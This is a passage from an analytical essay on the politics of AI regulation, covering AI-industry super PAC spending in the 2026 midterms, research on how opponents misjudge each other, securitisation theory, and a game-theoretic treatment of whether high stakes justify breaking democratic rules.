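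Leading the Future did badly in competitive races. Its biggest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points. American Mission and Building the Future, a new committee for supporters of data centres, spent $4.8 million on her. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The Republicans Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost after American Mission had spent more than $500,000 on each, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. But Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat the network had helped in his primary, kept his contested seat.

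Public First's lower rate isn't a fair measure of its influence either. Several of the Republicans it supported lost in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere. Its winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Rutinel unseated a Republican incumbent whom the network had spent $600,000 to oppose, but the national swing alone could explain his win, given the other Democratic gains listed in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The network's money more plausibly mattered in the North Carolina primary in March, which Valerie Foushee won narrowly with more than $1.6 million of its support.

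Spending on a safe seat can matter because the dominant party's primary decides who holds the seat, and primary voters often know little about the candidates. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober in his crowded March primary. If that money made a difference, a success rate based on November results would not show it.

According to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, and 76 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy still ranked higher among their concerns.

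Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. A single survey can't show that opposing data centres caused people to favour Democrats, since people may also pick up the view from candidates they already like. Asked the reasons for their views on data centres, 28 percent of respondents named the environment and only 13 percent a broad distrust of AI and its makers. The vote was a defeat for politicians close to the industry, but these answers make it weak evidence that the public shares Public First's concern about the most advanced models.

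### The retreat from contested races

Both networks had spent heavily in the spring. Sledge found that the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, less than a third of it in competitive races, and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, so a lack of money does not explain its caution.

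Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, thinks the companies underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI itself, so industry support could hurt a candidate. Sam Altman seemed to agree in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future gave a more flattering explanation, that money does more in primaries, where it can make a candidate known and influence their views on AI policy.

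The network's explanation fits the $27 million it spent on primaries, but not the roughly $10 million it then spent on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where money has the least effect. That spending makes more sense as a way to earn goodwill from future members of Congress. The desire for friends in both parties may also have kept the network out of close races. Close general elections help decide which party controls Congress, so a network that takes sides in them makes enemies in the other party. This has just happened to Leading the Future, since the party it opposed in South Carolina will control the Senate.

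### One industry on both sides

Critics object that the contest between the networks is a contest within the AI industry. Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Anthropic specified that the group could not spend the gift on elections. But Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and it does not have to disclose the source of that money. Even if Anthropic's gift went entirely to public education, it would have freed other donations for campaigns. Public First campaigns for transparency from AI companies, so its secrecy is an awkward weakness. Leading the Future also has a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

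The objection is strongest as a point about which options get funding. Anthropic's interests may coincide with some of the rules Public First wants, which is the basis of the regulatory-capture charge, but the two networks disagree about preemption, and voters gain something from hearing both. Neither network has put comparable money behind people who want to stop building superintelligence or data centres, and Anthropic needs data centres as much as OpenAI does.

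Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organisers founded in June with money from technology workers, tries to fill part of this gap. It campaigns for workers' rights and strict safety rules, and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. That complaint could apply to both networks, though its declared opponents are industry groups like Leading the Future. It spent $612,000 opposing Buckhout, and more than $1 million on campaigns against Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. All three lost, but two of them were Republicans in a Democratic year, so its record is open to the same doubts as other groups' records. It is also still small, with about $400,000 in the bank at the end of June, compared with Leading the Future's $31.5 million.

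Innovation Council Action, a newer group that favours deregulation, has also pledged about $100 million, according to The Next Web (2026). Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates the industry supports.

### How to tell whether money changed a vote

Campaign finance scholars who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about how this spending works. Brian Roberts of the University of Texas at Austin thinks the networks are electing "kindred spirits", candidates who already share their views. Paul Jorgensen of the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley expects the money to change how members of Congress vote. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, adds that members who received nothing may be afraid to anger an industry that spends so much.

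A vote that pleases a donor doesn't show which of these accounts is right, because the networks choose candidates who seem friendly. To show that money changed a vote, a researcher would need a legislator who took a public position before the spending and voted the other way afterwards. The researcher would also need to check that colleagues from the same party and similar districts, whom the network ignored, did not switch too. Otherwise, a change in public opinion or an instruction from party leaders might explain the vote. Testing Roberts's account requires comparing districts where a network's candidate narrowly won the primary with districts where one narrowly lost. If the legislators elected from the two groups vote differently, the money may have changed policy without changing anyone's mind.

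Fear is harder to test because every legislator could see what happened to Bores. Researchers could compare members who will face another primary with members who are retiring. If those running again dropped AI bills after June 2026 and the retiring members did not, fear of attack would be a plausible reason. But voters would push members who are running again towards stricter rules, so finding no difference would not prove that the threat had no effect.

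So far there is little sign that the money has changed politicians' votes. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds, a Republican, become governor-elect of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". That is closer to what the network wants, but he may already have held that view. The crypto industry's longer record is not much more encouraging for donors. The American Prospect reported that the industry failed to win Senate support for its most important bill despite its enormous spending on the midterms.

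Blocking a bill takes fewer votes than passing one, so a network's spending could be effective even if it swayed only a handful of cautious senators. The FRONTIER Act is a good test of this influence because the networks disagree about whether its preemption clause should be a ceiling or a floor. It would suggest that the spending mattered if a Democrat who had defended state AI laws voted for the ceiling after receiving Leading the Future's help, while similar Democrats without that help voted for the floor.

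## When opponents become rivals

The two networks that fought over Alex Bores's seat were trying to win by means that election law allows, not to change each other's minds. People in the AI debate also treat their opponents in gentler and harsher ways, which differ in what they permit.

An interlocutor is an opponent whose reasons one tries to answer and might be persuaded by. One can argue hard with an interlocutor but must be ready to concede a point. A rival is an opponent one tries to defeat within accepted rules, without trying to persuade or learn from them. One may outspend, outvote or sue a rival, or run unflattering advertisements about them. An enemy is an opponent whose right to take part one denies, which can lead to silencing them, driving them out of business or attacking them.

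In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party a year later, argued that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. He meant enemies as groups that could, in the extreme case, fight and kill each other. An enemy in this sense need not be wicked, and personal hatred does not make someone an enemy.

The Belgian theorist Chantal Mouffe agreed with Schmitt that nobody can remove conflict from politics, but she thought democracy could tame it. In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000) she contrasted the enemy with the adversary, whose ideas we fight but whose right to defend them we accept. Her definition of an adversary covers both interlocutors and rivals, but the two are still worth separating because rivals can follow every rule of democracy for years without learning anything from each other.

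These words describe conduct more than feelings. Marc Andreessen titled a section of his manifesto "The Enemy", but he listed ideas there and hoped to convert the people who held them, so he was not denying anyone's right to take part. Some conflicts fit none of the three categories. An ordinary contract dispute between a supplier and a customer, for example, ends when they settle the terms or part ways.

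### How the devil shift works

People can start treating someone they are talking with as a rival, or a rival as an enemy, without deciding to. *The Devil Shift* (Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin, 1987) offers one explanation, which Sabatier made part of the advocacy coalition framework. The devil shift is the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. For example, a campaigner who is certain that AI developers need outside oversight, and whose bill has just failed, might see opponents this way.

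1. The defeat threatens one of her core beliefs, not just a detail of the bill.
2. She discounts the other side's evidence. According to Weible and Nohrstedt, people cope with more information than they can process by filtering it through their beliefs, so what contradicts those beliefs tends not to get through.
3. She infers bad motives. People find it hard to hold a good opinion of themselves and of their opponents at once, and if the evidence looks one-sided to her, greed seems a better explanation for the opposition than honest disagreement.
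4. She overestimates her opponents' power. People remember losses more vividly than gains, and most participants in politics lose more often than they win.
5. Her coalition closes ranks. If the opponents are strong and malicious, doing nothing looks dangerous, so people who might have left the work to others join in. Leaders have a reason to exaggerate the threat, because it keeps members united.

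Once her side has united against its opponents, she hears less from them, so her mistakes at the second, third and fourth steps are less likely to be corrected.

Misjudging opponents' strength can hurt an advocate's own cause. Sabatier and colleagues point out that a group that overestimates its opponents wastes resources on them, while one that underestimates them loses. They give the example of the American Civil War general George McClellan, who refused to attack because he was convinced that Robert E. Lee's army was far larger than his. But they also note that most participants in the First World War seriously underestimated their opponents' strength. An advocate therefore has reason to check whether she is exaggerating, because her opponents may be as powerful as she fears.

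### What the tests found

Sabatier and colleagues surveyed 200 people involved in land use and water quality at Lake Tahoe, on the border of California and Nevada, where the conflict had been intense since the mid-1960s. According to *Dealing with bad guys* (Fischer, Ingold and colleagues, 2015), participants wrongly doubted their opponents' motives and reasonableness, as the theory predicted, but the findings on power were mixed. Later researchers compared surveys from 1984, 1990 and 2004 and found that fewer people showed the devil shift over time. The two sides had negotiated a new plan for the lake in 1987, and policymaking had become more cooperative.

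Fischer and colleagues looked for the devil shift in Switzerland, where it should be rare because the country's politics has a reputation for consensus. They conducted 212 interviews about the nine most important Swiss policy decisions between 2001 and 2006, from pensions to nuclear energy. They asked which participants had been very influential, then compared the answers of each organisation's opponents with those of all interviewees. On pensions, 87 percent of all interviewees named the Radical Democratic Party, compared with 100 percent of its left-wing opponents, which counts as a small exaggeration. Overall, however, opponents did not significantly exaggerate each other's power in any of the nine decisions, and in three they underestimated it.

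The same interviews gave much stronger support to the idea that people exaggerate disagreement. The researchers asked each organisation which others held views that differed from its own, then estimated how far apart two organisations really were by comparing how satisfied they were with the outcome. In seven of the nine decisions, the perceived gap was significantly wider than the estimated one, by 21 to 40 points on a 100-point scale.

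Part of that gap probably comes from the method. Fischer and colleagues used the same question about diverging views to sort organisations into opposing coalitions and to measure how far apart opponents thought they were, so opponents were bound to score high. The comparison also scored perceived disagreement as all or nothing but satisfaction on four levels. Two organisations that differed moderately could truthfully report disagreement and still look as if they were exaggerating.

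A Swedish study did find that each coalition tended to see the other as more powerful. Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020), in *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents in Swedish carnivore management*, surveyed members of the regional committees that help to manage wolves, bears and other large carnivores. In southern Sweden in 2013, all eight members of the conservation coalition named hunting among the most powerful interests, but only 21 percent of the 34 members of the hunting coalition did. In the hunting coalition, 74 percent named conservation, compared with a quarter of the conservation coalition. The pattern was the same in other regions and again in 2017, so sitting on joint committees had not removed it.

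Each Swedish coalition saw the other as stronger, and they can't both have been right. But Nilsson and colleagues had no separate measure of power, so their survey can't show which side was mistaken or by how much. They also did not ask about malice. They mention one study, of water policy in Indonesia, that confirmed both halves of the theory.

Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila, in *The Devil Shift and Brokerage Roles*, explain why significant effects of the devil shift, the tendency to overestimate opponents' influence, have been hard to find. People may also overestimate their allies' influence, which researchers call the angel shift, and the two errors can cancel out. Using surveys of climate policy in Finland, Sweden, Germany and Japan, they found that people in all four countries overestimated the influence of opposing organisations that linked them to other opponents they had no contact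 with. This makes sense, since people can easily imagine that an organisation has a great deal behind it when it is the only part of the other side they deal with.

Two studies link this error to more extreme beliefs. In a survey about fracking in New York, *The Space Between* (Katz, 2018) found that misjudgements of influence were associated with having lost a policy fight and with holding relatively extreme beliefs. *Mutual and Self Perceptions of Opposing Advocacy Coalitions* (Vogeler and Bandelow, 2018) examined the dispute over Stuttgart 21, a German railway project, and found that radical beliefs about the project best predicted how badly the two sides misread each other's motives. Most participants also mixed mainly with people who shared their core beliefs.

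People who want to change a policy may judge their opponents more harshly than people who want to keep it. Bäck and Lindholm (2014), in *Defending or Challenging the Status Quo*, asked 311 Swedish high school students whether teachers should be able to confiscate phones that disturb a class, which the existing rule did not allow. The students then rated how rational people on each side were, on a seven-point scale. Those who wanted to change the rule rated their opponents almost a full point below their allies, while the gap was only 0.2 points among those who wanted to keep it. Two more experiments ruled out the possibility that the challengers were just reacting to being in a minority.

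The Swedish result may not apply to AI policy, because a dispute about phones is much milder than one about extinction. It is also not obvious who the challengers are in AI policy, since people who want a first federal AI law are challenging the status quo in Congress, while people who want to repeal Colorado's law are challenging it in that state. If the result does apply, each camp should be least charitable where the other camp's rules are already in force.

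### Sorting and dislike are different things

In ideological sorting, separate disagreements line up so that one opinion predicts all the others. AI opinion would be fully sorted if someone's view of extinction risk predicted their views on open models, bias audits and data centres. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn that sorting makes stereotyping easier and raises the risk of destructive conflict. It also removes what they call "surprising validators", people whose support for the other side's idea makes it credible because nobody expected it. Bannon is one when he asks for AI models to be vetted.

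Two perfectly sorted camps could still see each other's beliefs and strength accurately. The devil shift is an error in which opponents misjudge these things, and it can arise over a single issue between people who agree about everything else. Sorting probably makes the error harder to correct, because fewer people have friends in both camps.

Disliking the other party is different from being misinformed about it. A Democrat may detest Republicans and still know how many Senate seats they hold. Opponents can also demonize each other without dividing along party lines. In AI policy, dislike of the other party is a poor guide to who opposes whom, since some of the bitterest arguments are between Republicans.

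### The quarrel after the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It also angered researchers who might have seemed natural allies in restraining AI companies, because they thought it neglected harms the industry was already causing.

Bristow and colleagues list the charges that the present-harms and catastrophic-risk camps have made against each other, stressing that they themselves reject these stereotypes. The charges concern evidence, motives, and power.

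| | Present-harms camp against catastrophic-risk camp | Catastrophic-risk camp against present-harms camp |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | It believes the hype, never explains how AI would kill everyone, and gives probabilities without data | It dismisses loss of control without sound arguments and ignores how fast AI is improving |
| Motives | It is an elite that worries about extinction because ordinary harms fall on other people, and its ideas descend from eugenics | It uses insults in place of arguments, and its complaints are really about status |
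| Power | It has the money, the recruits and the sympathetic officials, and has "hijacked" the conversation | It punishes people socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith |

Charges about evidence are normal in a debate. People could answer them with a detailed account of how an AI system might escape control, or with a reason why no system could. But people cannot use a forecast, however careful, to answer the accusation that they hold it for bad reasons. Some critics went further and wrote that the other camp's concerns had no value. On the catastrophic-risk side, people compared work on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

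This looks like the devil shift, but it is hard to prove. Bristow and colleagues argue that both camps want enforceable rules, support many of the same proposals, and think technology companies neglect their responsibilities. If they are right, the quarrel exaggerated the distance between the camps, as the theory predicts. But this is the judgement of three scholars who want the camps to get along, not a survey finding. They also identify real disagreements about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and about whether to give priority to the largest number of people, including future ones, or to those who are worst off now.

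Not every accusation about motives is false. Some present-harms researchers lost their jobs after raising concerns, sometimes at companies that later funded the other camp's priorities. Members of the catastrophic-risk camp publicly gloated about their media coverage. A person who concluded from such things that the other side did not care about her work could have been right.

The two camps ended up mostly as rivals. They competed for attention, grants and influence with legislators, and many of their members stopped expecting to persuade the other side. Calling the other camp's founding ideas eugenic was an attack on its legitimacy and a step towards enmity, but neither camp tried to stop the other from publishing or lobbying. Groups from both camps later backed some of the same bills.

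### Harder cases from 2025 and 2026

The researchers in that quarrel could do little more than criticize each other. Since 2025, people with more power have joined in, and how they use that power matters more.

Officials and their allies use the word "doomer" for people who warn of catastrophe. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. Leicht finds the choice of target odd, since he considers safety advocates the most pro-technology and least left-leaning of the Tech Right's opponents. He attributes it to old feuds within Silicon Valley, real mistakes by the safety movement, and the low political risk of attacking a group with no senators. Calling people "doomers" attributes a temperament to them instead of answering their reasons, so it doesn't treat them as partners in a debate. But the targets kept lobbying and sometimes won. An official's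 harsh words are still rivalry unless he uses his office to act on them.

**Legal demands on critics.** Also in October 2025, Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding, among other things, his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI issued it as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, also received one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had backed Musk's side in the case and that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics. Both groups denied being funded by Musk.

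A subpoena is a legitimate tool, and a court can narrow one that is too broad, so this case is still rivalry, but a borderline example. Messages with legislators about an AI bill have little to do with whether Musk paid for a legal brief, and a tiny organisation may decide it cannot afford to keep criticising the company. If OpenAI wanted that result, it was using the rules to push critics out of the debate. Its intentions are not on record, and at least one senior employee publicly objected to the tactic.

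The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began as an ordinary one. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful missions a military carries out. It could have bought from another supplier, but Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems.

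Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. The government's measures came closer to enmity than any other institutional act in this dispute, because the government treated a domestic critic as a threat to national security and tried to cut it off from customers as well as from its own contracts. The dispute still seems to have fallen short of enmity in Schmitt's sense, since Anthropic kept its right to sue and its leaders joined Trump in signing the White House accord seven months after Hegseth's announcement.

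In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat that police linked to a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Stop AI said it had warned the authorities about him. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, and prosecutors said he was carrying a document about the danger AI poses to humanity. An attack like this is enmity in Schmitt's full sense, whatever the attacker believed about the stakes. Whether any stakes could justify treating people as enemies is a separate question.

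These were the acts of individuals, and the organisations closest to their beliefs disowned them. Pause AI, which wants governments to halt advanced AI development, condemned the firebombing. That is evidence against describing the catastrophic-risk camp as violent, but nobody outside the case can judge whether the camp's language influenced the man.

### How well each side judged the other's power

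In the dispute between the Tech Right and safety advocates, the most common mistake in 2025 was to underestimate the opponent. Leicht wrote that autumn that people on the Tech Right saw no reason to compromise because they believed they had all the leverage, while safety advocates were waiting for the Tech Right to collapse. He thought both were wrong, and events have mostly supported his view. The Tech Right failed to get preemption into the defence bill and will face a Democratic Congress in January. But it got its executive order within days of that failure and was still shaping White House policy a year later. This pattern resembles the Swiss results more than the Swedish ones.

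In his manifesto, Andreessen treated the catastrophic-risk and present-harms camps as parts of one campaign, although they were publicly accusing each other of hype, bad faith and worse that same year. His mistake resembles what psychologists call out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of another group as more alike than they are.

The present-harms camp was partly right about the catastrophic-risk camp, which was better funded, better organised and had allies in government. The hundreds of millions of dollars from Coefficient Giving and the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act reflect those advantages. But the catastrophic-risk camp did not control legislation, as the veto of SB 1047 and the loss of mandatory audits from SB 53 showed.

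Money complicates all these judgements because an organisation can gain from looking stronger than it is. Leading the Future's announced total was nearly twice what its super PACs had reported. A legislator who believed the larger figure and dropped an AI bill would have been relying on the network's own announcement rather than showing the devil shift.

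## Whether high stakes justify treating opponents as enemies

Someone who thinks her opponents could bring about a disaster has an argument for treating them as enemies, whose right to take part in politics she denies. It has four premises:

1. The outcome would be catastrophic or impossible to reverse.
2. These opponents make it more likely.
3. Persuading them, or enough other people, would take too long.
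4. Preventing the outcome matters more than ordinary restraint, such as accepting a lost vote or leaving critics free to speak.

If all four premises are true, ordinary restraint should give way. Someone who believes only that the outcome would be catastrophic has a reason to campaign hard, and if she also blames particular people, she has a reason to campaign against them. The rules allow both kinds of rivalry, but the last two premises would give her a reason to break those rules.

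The argument can be made about any catastrophe, so people with opposite forecasts can all use it. Someone in the catastrophic-risk camp would cite human extinction and blame AI developers. An accelerationist would cite the deaths that AI could have prevented and blame regulators, while a national security hawk might cite Chinese dominance and blame anyone who wants to slow American companies.

### Talisse's "democrat's dilemma"

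In *The Moral Conflict of Democratic Citizenship*, the philosopher Robert Talisse (2021) thinks that conscientious citizens are the ones tempted by this reasoning. They have a duty to pursue justice and a duty to treat other citizens as equals, which includes listening to them. When people disagree about justice, their opponents look "not only wrong, but in the wrong", so listening feels like a concession to injustice. Talisse calls this conflict the democrat's dilemma, with a small "d" because it affects people in every party. In *Sustaining democracy*, a blog post about his book of that name, he adds that hearing opponents out can also make allies doubt one's commitment. He thinks people can manage the dilemma but never eliminate it.

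Talisse thinks there are limits to the argument that opponents are entitled to civil treatment, so he appeals instead to the angry citizen's desire to win. He argues that cutting off her opponents will damage her own coalition through what he calls belief polarisation. People who mostly talk to others who agree with them come to hold more extreme versions of their shared views, with more confidence.

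In an interview with Berman (2024), *'There's Nothing Inevitable or Permanent about Democracy'*, Talisse gave some examples from experiments. People who agree that Denver is high above sea level give higher figures the longer they discuss it. Mock jurors who agree that a defendant is guilty choose harsher punishments after talking than they had said they would accept. Groups also become more willing to take risks. People who would have responded to police brutality with a candlelight vigil may, after a long talk with allies, propose setting police cars on fire.

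Talisse says that as people become more extreme, they also demand more conformity. They look for impostors among their allies, rely on a few prominent members to decide who belongs, and expel people over small disagreements. Talisse's essay *The democrat's dilemma*, on Oxford University Press's blog, describes the end point as a shrinking group of hardliners hostile to their former friends. He concludes that citizens have a moral duty to keep up democratic relations even with opponents they detest, because the duty to pursue justice includes preserving the means of achieving it.

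The fight over the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws partly supports his argument. The moratorium's opponents needed Republican senators, and requiring everyone in the coalition to share one view on extinction or immigration would have driven some of those senators away. But a small group can sometimes succeed without a broad coalition, as the Tech Right did when it got its executive order.

Talisse's argument also depends on how soon the harm arrives. If purging moderates would take ten years to ruin a coalition, that matters little to someone who thinks the decisive choice about AI will come in two years.

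Vallier (2023), in *Sustaining Democracy*, a review of Talisse's book, accepts the dilemma but raises several objections. He thinks it isn't only about justice, since citizens who care most about mercy, for example, face it too. It also applies to AI, where people may agree about what is just but disagree about what is dangerous. He adds that moving a decision to a lower level of government can remove the dilemma. If states set their own abortion laws, neither side has to tolerate a national policy it finds unjust. This works for some AI disputes, such as how to regulate hiring software. It can't settle a dispute about extinction, because a model that escaped control in one state would not be confined to that state.

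Vallier's other main objection is that Talisse relies too heavily on individuals. Talisse recommends that citizens spend time alone thinking about politics. Vallier doubts this will change most people's attitudes and would rather change institutions, for example by adopting voting rules that produce more than two parties. People in every democracy talk to others who agree with them, but Americans are unusually hostile across party lines, so such talk can't fully explain the hostility.

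Vallier and Talisse both concede that some opponents may be beyond reach. Vallier's example is a candidate who wins an election by promising genocide. When Berman asked what a transgender person owes someone who would deny their right to exist, Talisse said there might not be much to be done in such a case. But he worries that people "overpopulate that category" with anyone who is unlike them.

### What calling something an existential threat permits

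Talisse describes how citizens talk themselves into extreme measures, and securitisation theory describes how officials and experts win permission for them. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars known as the Copenhagen School developed the theory in the 1990s. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that an issue may begin outside politics and then become political, meaning that the public argues about it and governments handle it through normal procedures. Someone securitises the issue by presenting it as an urgent threat to survival, which takes it "beyond the established rules of the game".

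*Against Aschenbrenner*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the idea of an AI race, notes that the speaker needs authority in the eyes of an audience, and that the audience has to accept the claim. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out that a successful securitisation means the portrayal was persuasive, not that the danger is real. The theory therefore explains how people come to accept that restraint should give way, but not whether they are right.

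Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare ordinary politics with two ways of treating AI as a security matter. They adapted the scheme from earlier work, and the AI examples here are illustrations.

| Framing | What it describes | What it justifies | An example in AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Direct harm to something that must survive | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy | A secret government project to build advanced AI before China does |
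| Risk | Conditions that could lead to harm | Precautions and safety margins | Tests for dangerous abilities before release |
| Ordinary politics | A problem that people can manage | Trade-offs with other goods | Weighing the cost of audits against their benefits |

Researchers coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. One was a report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised Congress and the president, and it mentioned China 696 times. "Militarisation" made up 10.67 percent of the codes they gave that report, compared with 1.6 percent for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Regulation" made up 3.34 percent of the codes for the report and 20.32 percent for the order. The difference is unsurprising, since a commission on national security will naturally write about armed forces.

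They also class the 2023 statement on extinction risk as threat framing on a global scale. This is debatable, because the statement asked governments to make the risk a priority, which they can do through ordinary laws and budgets.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that many AI rules don't need an emergency. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report on their training and test results, much as drug companies and aircraft makers have to report to regulators. They think people would probably have to see AI as a security threat before the government could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. So an advocate who wants only reporting rules gains little by declaring an emergency, and she may frighten people who would have supported the rules anyway.

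Emergency language doesn't determine policy either. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China. It argues that existential-risk narratives attract attention and resources in all three, but that local institutions turn them into different measures.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a powerful group could claim to speak for humanity, present its own interests as everyone's, and use them to justify emergency powers. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. An emergency response to a threat can end when the threat does, but a response to risks may never end because there will always be another risk. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads towards surveillance of the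 whole planet.

An emergency doesn't have to involve an enemy. A government can order people out of a flooded valley without blaming anyone for the flood. Enmity begins when someone claims that particular opponents make the disaster more likely. Once officials have declared an emergency, someone who merely objects to their measures can start to look like part of the danger.

### A repeated game

Talisse's and Vallier's arguments both assume that politics will continue. Vallier says that citizens must let people with mistaken views of justice prevail "at least for an election cycle", which is easier to accept if there will be another cycle. A simple game shows how much depends on this assumption. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured payoffs like these in AI politics.

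Two coalitions each decide whether to keep to the rules or break them, for example by using public office to silence the other side. Each coalition's payoff in a single round depends on what both do:

| | The other side keeps the rules | The other side breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rules | 3 | 0 |
| Break the rules | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, each side gets more by breaking the rules, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side follows them, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side breaks them. Both sides therefore break them and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by following them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

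Now suppose the game may continue, and each side keeps the rules until the other breaks them, then breaks them in every later round. Let *d* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Keeping the rules is worth 3 / (1 − *d*) in total, and breaking them is worth 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Keeping them is at least as good when

*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

If every payoff is 100 times larger, the calculation becomes (500 − 300) / (500 − 100), which is still 0.5. Raising the stakes in every round by the same factor does not change the result, because the gain from cheating and the loss when the other side stops cooperating grow in proportion.

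Expecting the end soon can make cooperation fail. If each round has a 60 percent chance of being the last, *d* is 0.4, so keeping the rules is worth 5 and breaking them about 5.67.

Cooperation can also fail if the stakes in the present round are much higher than in later ones. With *d* at 0.9, players can expect nine more rounds. A player who breaks the rules gains 2 points now but loses 2 in each later round, or 18 in total. The gain exceeds that loss only if the present stakes are more than nine times as high as the later ones.

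The two effects combine. Suppose the present decision is exceptional and that, if politics survives it, *d* returns to 0.9 permanently. The table shows how much higher the stakes must be in the present round than in later ones for breaking the rules to be the better choice.

| Chance that there is a next round | Size at which breaking the rules starts to pay |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 times later rounds |
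| 50% | 5 times |
| 20% | 2 times |
| 10% | The same size |

People's reasons for following the rules of ordinary politics depend more on whether they expect the outcome to be final than on how much they think is at stake. People who think AI will be as important as electricity, but expect decades of elections and lawsuits about it, have good reason to follow the rules. Someone who thinks the next two years will settle everything has much less reason, even if she thinks no more is at stake. This applies to an accelerationist who believes the first country to build superintelligence will rule the rest, as well as to someone who expects extinction.

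A Law & Liberty review of Talisse's book points out that a side that stays civil alone is at a disadvantage, which in this game means scoring 0 while the other side scores 5. But the strategy that sustains cooperation is conditional, so neither side has to keep losing this way. It is also unforgiving, so if one side mistakes a harsh but legal advertisement for a broken rule, cooperation ends for good. People who exaggerate their opponents' malice will make this mistake more often, so a strategy that forgives an occasional offence would work better in practice.

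The game so far leaves out the best argument for breaking the rules, which is that doing so could make a next round more likely. Suppose the chance of a next round is 50 percent if she keeps the rules and 90 percent if she breaks them. Breaking them also lowers the value of every later round from 3 to 1, which lowers the total value of later rounds from 30 to 10. Keeping the rules is then worth 3 + 0.5 × 30 = 18 and breaking them is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, so she should still keep them.

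She could reply that these payoffs count only political advantage, and that being alive is worth far more. If each round played adds 100 points for being alive, the totals become 618 for keeping the rules and 1,014 for breaking them. Raising the chance of survival by a single percentage point would be enough to make breaking the rules the better choice. Her case then depends almost entirely on whether breaking the rules would make survival more likely.

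### Objections to each premise

**The forecast may be wrong.** If Eliezer Yudkowsky had believed in 1998 that the stakes excused breaking the rules, he would have broken them to bring about what he now thinks will kill everyone. A person who silences her critics also loses the people most likely to notice her mistakes.

Uncertain risks can still justify action, though. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), on international law, places AI among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. It argues that such a risk could in theory still require precautionary regulation, and criticizes opponents for using the uncertainty to ignore calls for action. That is a good argument for passing laws, which a later legislature can repeal, but a weaker one for measures that are hard to undo.

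Doubts about the premises also compound. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the four, and treats them as independent, should be only 41 percent sure that all of them are true. She might think that is enough when extinction is at stake, but she also has to consider how acting could make things worse.

Opponents may not be making an AI catastrophe more likely. Nobody has settled whether Anthropic increases or reduces the danger, so a critic who helped destroy the company might remove the most careful developer and leave the less careful ones.

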